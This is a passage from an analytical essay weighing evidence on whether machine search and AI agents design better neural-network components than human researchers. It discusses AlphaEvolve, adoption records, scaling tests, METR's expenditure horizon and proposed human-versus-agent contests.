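The best-documented gains come from AlphaEvolve, the system of language models that was later used to search for activation functions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. By then, Google had used the rule for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, which Google then included in the design of an upcoming AI chip.

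A third gain affected the training of Gemini, Google's main language model. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster. (A kernel is the low-level code that carries out an operation on a processor.) Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Together the two figures imply that this kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time:

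0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01.

A faster kernel calculates the same product as the old one, apart from rounding, so it isn't a new component. A model trained on the same data for the same number of steps would be practically the same with either kernel. A new activation function or optimizer changes what the network computes or what it learns. Google benefits from a 1% saving either way, but only a new component would support the claim that machines can design better neural networks.

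Kernels are also much easier to test. An engineer can compare the new kernel's output with the old one's and time both on the actual chip at the actual matrix sizes. The search needs no proxy task, and the measured speed has little noise. A new optimizer, by contrast, may need a billion-parameter training run before anyone can trust it. This difference probably explains why code was the first thing that programs improved in production.

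Moonshot divided the work in a similar way. The company says an early version of K3 did most of Moonshot's kernel optimization late in the model's development. Arxiviq describes one case in which K3 cut the running time of the kernel for attention residuals from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. People had designed the attention residuals. GMT8 Press' *Kimi's release of technical report receives praise from Musk* (2026) credits three of Moonshot's founders and dozens of researchers.

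In one research project, AlphaEvolve has come closer to designing components. Google DeepMind used it to improve a training procedure that searches for ways to multiply small matrices. In 15 steps, AlphaEvolve changed the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss function, among other things. The improved procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. This shows that such a system can redesign several parts of training at once, although the task was a narrow mathematical problem and not training a language model.

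Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, reports that Google has since used the system's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. A summary by daily.dev lists more chip circuits and a database that rewrites 20% less data. It also says the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a transformer. Klarna's gain could equally have come from faster code or from a new component.

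Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can audit their strongest models in the same way, because the companies don't publish the full designs.

### Does low adoption mean that machine designs are worse?

The obvious inference from the table is that developers looked at what search had to offer and preferred human designs. But the number of adopted designs depends on how many designs there were to choose from, and people have produced far more. Suppose that searches have produced 100 serious candidates. The chance that a leading model contains none of them depends on how often a typical candidate succeeds:

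| Chance that a given design succeeds | Expected number adopted | Chance that none is adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 0.6% |

If human designs succeed once in 1,000 attempts and machine designs succeed ten times as often, there is still about a one-in-three chance that none of 100 machine designs would succeed. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the human success rate must be low. Kunc and Kléma's survey covers 400 activation functions, most of them human designs, and leading language models use only a handful. A record with no successes would rule out the idea that machine designs are usually worth adopting, but it couldn't show that they are worse than human ones.

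Companies have used a few machine-discovered components. NVIDIA used squared ReLU in Nemotron-4, and Google used Lion to train its model for predicting ad clicks.

#### Secrecy and the cost of switching

The limited track record is even weaker evidence because Google, OpenAI or Anthropic may use machine-designed components without saying so. Google has a reason to publicise AlphaEvolve's successes, because it sells access to the system. A new component in Gemini would be good advertising, and the 2025 announcement didn't mention one, which is slight evidence that Google had none at the time. The evidence is only slight because Google would also have a reason to hide a better component from competitors, who learn little from hearing that a kernel became 23% faster.

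A good component can also go unused because it is too much trouble to support. *Navigating LLM Valley* points out that a new optimizer affects how thousands of processors divide the optimizer's memory and exchange data, and how large the saved copies of a model are. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek added a lookup memory called Engram to the model but left out a small convolution from its original Engram design. The convolution improved performance, but not by enough to justify complicating the software that runs the model.

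Human-designed components also require extra computing and engineering work, but they often come with people willing to provide both. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot's attention residuals add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model. Moonshot's own engineers wanted the component and could write fast code for it. An academic search for new components usually ends with a paper and some code for a small model.

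Muon shows that a design from outside can overcome this disadvantage. Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* describes how Moonshot adapted it to larger models in February 2025 by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates. That July, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 used a version of it. By 2026, the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4, K3 and GLM-5 used it too.

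DeepSeek adopted Muon even though it wasn't easy, so developers will evidently do a lot of work for an optimizer they believe in. Muon needs whole tables of weights, so DeepSeek had to change how its processors share the optimizer's work. DeepSeek also runs ten iterations of Muon's calculation for evening out an update, instead of the usual five. The last two iterations use different coefficients, which would take a value of 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

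Lion would have been easier to adopt than Muon, because it came out more than a year earlier, needs no more memory and, like AdamW, updates every weight separately. Yet neither DeepSeek-V4 nor K3 uses it, and the difficulty of switching can't explain why. Lion's test results can explain it, since they showed no reliable advantage over a tuned AdamW on language models. Adoption here is consistent with the controlled tests but adds little evidence beyond them.

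#### When the searches ran

The audit tests older search methods. Most of the searches that could have influenced these models used random changes, reinforcement learning or language models much weaker than today's. The strongest agents' optimizer recipes date from May to August 2026, and K3 came out in July, so it could hardly have included them. If a machine-designed optimizer spread as quickly as Muon did, it would reach a very large model in 2027 and become common in 2028.

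The track record deserves some weight as a test of the search methods that produced it. Google began spending heavily on automated search in 2016, first for image classifiers and later for optimizers such as VeLO and Lion. Google also trained some of the world's largest models, so its search teams didn't have to persuade another company to try their designs. For language models, this work has produced one activation function that people had already found, another that a few developers use, and perhaps a convolution. Google's researchers found more than that by hand in the same period, including the transformer, although many more of them were designing by hand than working on search.

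#### What developers needed

The searches may also have focused on the wrong components and measures. They mostly varied activation functions, image-network layers and optimizers, and scored them by accuracy or loss on small models. Developers have recently put much of their effort into handling long texts efficiently. Raschka describes every component change in K3 except attention residuals as making the model more efficient.

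DeepSeek-V4's attention has a benefit that a small proxy task would miss. Some layers merge the stored data for every 4 tokens into one entry, and the larger model reads at most 1,024 of these entries for each new token. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and read all the entries. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects from 250,000 entries and the second reads about 7,800. At that length, the larger model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the stored data. A search that trained small models on short texts would measure almost none of this benefit, and might reject the design for a slightly higher loss.

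K3 saves memory in a different way, by using Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 attention layers. The memory these layers use doesn't grow with the text. SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, calculates that K3 stores 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used latent attention. The Kimi Delta Attention layers also keep track of word order, so K3 can do without a position encoding. A search that replaced one component at a time would probably have missed this combination, because removing the position encoding from an ordinary transformer usually makes it worse.

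This excuses the search algorithms more than machine design as a whole, because choosing a problem worth solving is part of designing a component, and people chose the problem in these searches. They could have searched for more efficient attention, as the ASI-ARCH researchers did in 2025. Their system started from DeltaNet, and that July they published more than 100 linear attention designs. Later that year, Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention, a human-designed descendant of DeltaNet. It is now used in K3 and, according to Raschka, in GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither K3 nor DeepSeek-V4 uses any of ASI-ARCH's designs.

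The two designs had similar ancestry and came out within months of each other, so comparing their adoption is about as fair a test as the record offers. But Moonshot had tested its layer in a 48-billion-parameter model before building K3, while ASI-ARCH's largest models had 1.3 billion parameters. No developer would risk a trillion-parameter training run on a result at that size, whether a person or a machine had designed the layer. Moonshot's layer may have been adopted because it is better, or only because Moonshot could pay to test it at a larger scale.

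## What experiment would settle the question?

No single experiment would settle it, because the dispute involves three separate claims. Machines might beat people on small models with gains that vanish at scale, or find a lasting improvement that people would soon have found too. Each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result against the optimists | Result against the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
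| Machines find better components at equal cost | Human and machine teams work on the same problem with the same budget | Human designs are better on average | Machine designs are better on average |
| The gains survive scaling | Researchers compare the winners with a tuned baseline at several sizes and predict the gap at a larger one | The saving in computing shrinks towards nothing | The saving holds steady or grows |
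| Machines find what people would not have found | Organisers keep machine designs secret and wait to see whether people publish them | People soon publish most of them | Most of the useful ones stay unmatched for years |

Both sides should agree on the rules and write down their predictions before the experiment starts, since almost any result can seem obvious afterwards. Before the shadow evaluations described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the organisers asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but that didn't happen.

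### People against machines on an equal budget

Suppose ten human teams and ten teams of agents each try to improve the same optimizer, starting from the same code. Their budgets could be equal in either money or computing. Say each team has $30,000 and a processor costs $3 an hour. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $24,000 for four weeks, which leaves enough for 2,000 processor-hours. Agents that use $3,000 of model time could buy 9,000. Equal spending suits a company deciding what to pay for, while equal computing better tests who has the better ideas. Running the contest both ways would show how much of any win by the agents came from cheap labour.

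Each team should also decide how to divide its computing between small and large models, because that decision is part of research. Lyu and colleagues tested this with five agents on language-model tasks. They replaced two of the three full-size training runs with a computing allowance that the agents could use as they chose on models of 51 to 345 million parameters. Four of the five agents then scored worse.

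The organisers would keep some tasks secret until every team had submitted one design. They would also need to check that their small tasks are informative. Lyu and colleagues accept a scaled-down task only if the existing human-designed methods rank in the same order on it as in the published results.

Independent staff would then tune every submission and the best existing design, using the same number of trials for each, and train them all from new random starts. They should compare the average human design with the average machine design, because the best of ten depends more on luck. With ten teams on each side, the two averages would have to differ by about 0.9 times the typical spread between teams to reach two standard errors. The contest could therefore detect a large advantage but would often miss a small one.

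RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, is an early version of such a contest. It includes seven research-engineering tasks and 71 attempts by 61 human experts. Agents did better than the experts with small time budgets and worse with large ones. But each human attempt lasted only eight hours, very little time to invent and test a component.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people start to produce more improvement per dollar than the agent does.

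METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records took 142 hours and cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model's estimates for the other records, scaled up to match the contributors' figures, gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain therefore costs about $2,400 of human labour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

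METR then ran six models from a March 2026 record, spending up to about $10,000 on each. When it retested their programs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no progress. Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human labour per 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
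| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

In the middle row, people would achieve a 1.3% gain for $3,300, about the same as Opus 4.8 did for that amount. For $10,000, people would achieve a 4% gain, while Opus 4.8 achieved only about 1.5%.

The main weakness is that no human team took part. The figures for the human side come from people's memories and a language model's guesses, and METR says they probably leave out a lot of work. The 142 hours exclude about 500 hours that one of the two contributors had spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. The two sides also spent their money very differently. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, whereas each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

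The horizon also measures training speed rather than the quality of components. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The measure works only if agents' progress levels off sooner than people's. If agents kept up at every budget, they would have no horizon, which would be strong evidence for the optimists.

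### A ladder of model sizes

To test whether a gain lasts, researchers can measure it at several model sizes, fit a trend, and predict the gain at a larger size before training there. The table below uses results from Xin's study of the Muon variant with weakening weight decay as an example. It shows how far the variant was ahead of ordinary Muon, in bits per byte of text. The last row is a prediction, because Xin planned that size but didn't train it.

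| Parameters used per token | Lead with shared settings | Lead after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |
| 50.7 million (predicted) | 0.019 | 0.006 |

The predictions assume that the lead follows a power law,

lead = a · Nᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters used per token. If b is positive, the lead grows with size, and if b is negative, it shrinks. The best fit for the tuned comparison has b = 0.17, so each doubling of size increases the lead by about 13%. With shared settings b is −0.18, and each doubling cuts the lead by about 12%. The same design therefore seems to be fading when the baseline is badly tuned and improving when it is well tuned. The shared settings suited ordinary Muon worst at the smallest size, which exaggerated the variant's lead there.

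Three points don't determine a trend well. At the smallest size, the lead varied between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. If it varies as much at the other sizes, the predicted lead of 0.006 could be from about 0.004 to 0.010. A measured lead of at least 0.004 at 50.7 million parameters would support a lasting gain. A lead below 0.002, the threshold Xin chose in advance for practical importance, would suggest that the gain vanishes as models grow. A result in between would require testing a still larger model. Each run would take about 16 days on the single small processor that Xin used.

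A design's lead in loss can shrink as models grow, even if the design still saves the same share of computing. Suppose it saves 10% at every size. As models grow, their loss approaches a floor, so the differences between designs shrink too. If a model's distance from the floor halves, the lead also halves, although the design still saves 10%. Researchers should therefore convert each lead into computing saved. By roughly that measure, the advantage of the optimizers in Wen and colleagues' study did shrink as models grew.

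The baseline also needs retuning at each size. Xin predicted the best settings for the third size from the two smaller ones, and relying on those predictions would have reduced the measured lead from 0.0051 to 0.0045. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the ADANA optimizer's advantage over AdamW shrank with scale when one setting was 0.75 but grew with scale at 0.85, where ADANA saved about 40% of the computing.

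The choice of curve also matters. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that fitting a separate curve to each optimizer gives unstable results, and recommends using the same exponents for all of them and fitting only a few scaling factors for each. Sharing exponents makes the predictions steadier, but it largely assumes that each optimizer saves a constant share of compute, which is what the ladder is meant to test. The final check should therefore be a real training run at the largest size the compute budget allows.

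### The OpenRSI Index

OpenRSI, a research group with partners at several universities and companies, is building a ladder for agents. Its OpenRSI Index appeared as an early preview in September 2026. In the pre-training task, an agent designs an optimizer and tries to beat AdamH, a human recipe, on six models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 550 million | 2.9 billion | 18 |
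| 837 million | 3.6 billion | 28 |
| 998 million | 5.0 billion | 31 |
| 1.4 billion | 10.6 billion | 303 |
| 1.9 billion | 14.8 billion | 286 |
| 2.5 billion | 18.6 billion | 2,932 |

Each attempt has a budget of 18,432 H100-hours, equal to running 128 H100s for six days. That is enough to train all six models about five times. The largest model takes about four-fifths of the computing each time, so agents will have to rely mostly on the smaller models, as developers do.

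This is much closer to real model development than the speedrun, but it lacks a human team with the same budget. An agent that beats AdamH will have improved on one existing recipe, and people might have improved on it too with 18,432 hours of computing. The ladder also varies the number of training tokens per parameter along with model size. The three smaller models train on 4 to 5 tokens per parameter and the three larger ones on 7 to 8, so a change in the gain between the third and fourth models could come from longer training instead of size. Xin avoided this by using 120 tokens per active parameter throughout. The largest model is also only about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.

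The organisers could also use the ladder for the contest between people and machines. Training 20 submissions and a baseline once each on the five smaller models would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, less than the budget for one agent's attempt. Tuning and repeated runs would add to that. The organisers could reserve the largest model for a few finalists.

### Would people have found it anyway?

It is easier to test whether a design is new than whether people would have missed it. Organisers could rewrite all the human and machine designs in the same style, mix them up, and ask experts to look for each part in earlier literature. The experts shouldn't know who made which design, because that could affect how original it seems. They will still disagree, since about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective in experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If judges of novelty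 are similar, averaging the scores of four independent judges would reduce the subjective share to a fifth.

A program could help by measuring how much a design differs from existing ones, as *When AI Designs AI* (2026) does for methods written by agents. But a random formula is also very different from anything in the literature, so the judges should consider only designs that have already proved useful.

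Even if a machine design passes both tests and none of the ten human teams comes up with it, the wider field might still have found it soon. If each team had a 5% chance of finding the design, all ten would miss it 60% of the time. With 50 such teams, there would be a 92% chance that at least one found it.

A better test would use the whole field as the control group. Organisers would store each machine design in a sealed, dated record and check after two or three years whether people had published the same design. But useful designs would go unused in the meantime, companies would have little reason to take part, and the people who published a matching design might have used AI to find it.

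Most existing tests do the reverse, hiding something that people found to see whether machines can find it too. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations both do this. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) withholds from agents the new method in each of five published papers, but gives them the data, the baselines and the scoring code. Such tests can show that machines fail to match people, but a success would show only that machines can find what people have already found. In the shadow evaluations, the human researchers noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own, which is slight evidence that people and language models tend to consider similar ideas.

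### Models that have read the literature

These tests are unfair if the model has already seen the answer. When METR started agents from a 2024 speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named changes people made after that record, so METR left those runs out of its results. In its main runs, no model showed any knowledge of later records.

One solution is to train a model only on older text. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose testing whether AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. For example, a model trained on text up to 2014 could try to invent batch normalization. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows how to check whether newer text has leaked into such a model's training data, by asking it about events before and after its cutoff date. If it can answer questions about later events,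 there was a leak. But a model without recent text and code would probably be a much weaker researcher than today's agents, so its failure would be weak evidence about what those agents can do.

Another solution is to make a model forget an algorithm and see whether it can reinvent it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three small open models not to recall a famous algorithm, and then gave them a problem that required it. They did this for 20 algorithms. Without hints, the models recovered 11 of the 20 between them, and those tended to be simple. The models may have kept some hidden knowledge of the algorithms, which would make them look more inventive than they are. But they had at most 12 billion parameters, so much larger models could do better.

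Using new problems avoids most of this trouble. The agents will still know the general literature, but so will the human teams.

### Mixed teams and private results

People increasingly work with AI, so a contest between people alone and agents alone leaves out the most common arrangement. Adding mixed teams would help show whether people still improve on what agents do alone, and whether agents improve on what people do alone. METR would like to see an experiment that compares people with and without AI help, but says it would be difficult to organise. It also warns that people have sometimes done worse with AI than without it.

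Companies that train large models may already have the most informative results, unpublished, because they test many candidate components and can afford to test them at the largest sizes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments develop confidential reporting on how far AI has automated AI research, which might be published only as industry-wide totals.

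Suggested data include how companies divide their computing and how much of their research spending goes to capital. Companies could also report how many human and machine designs they tested at each size and how many of each reached a finished model, which would allow a direct comparison of success rates. Someone would still have to decide how to classify a component when a researcher suggested the idea and an agent wrote and tuned it.
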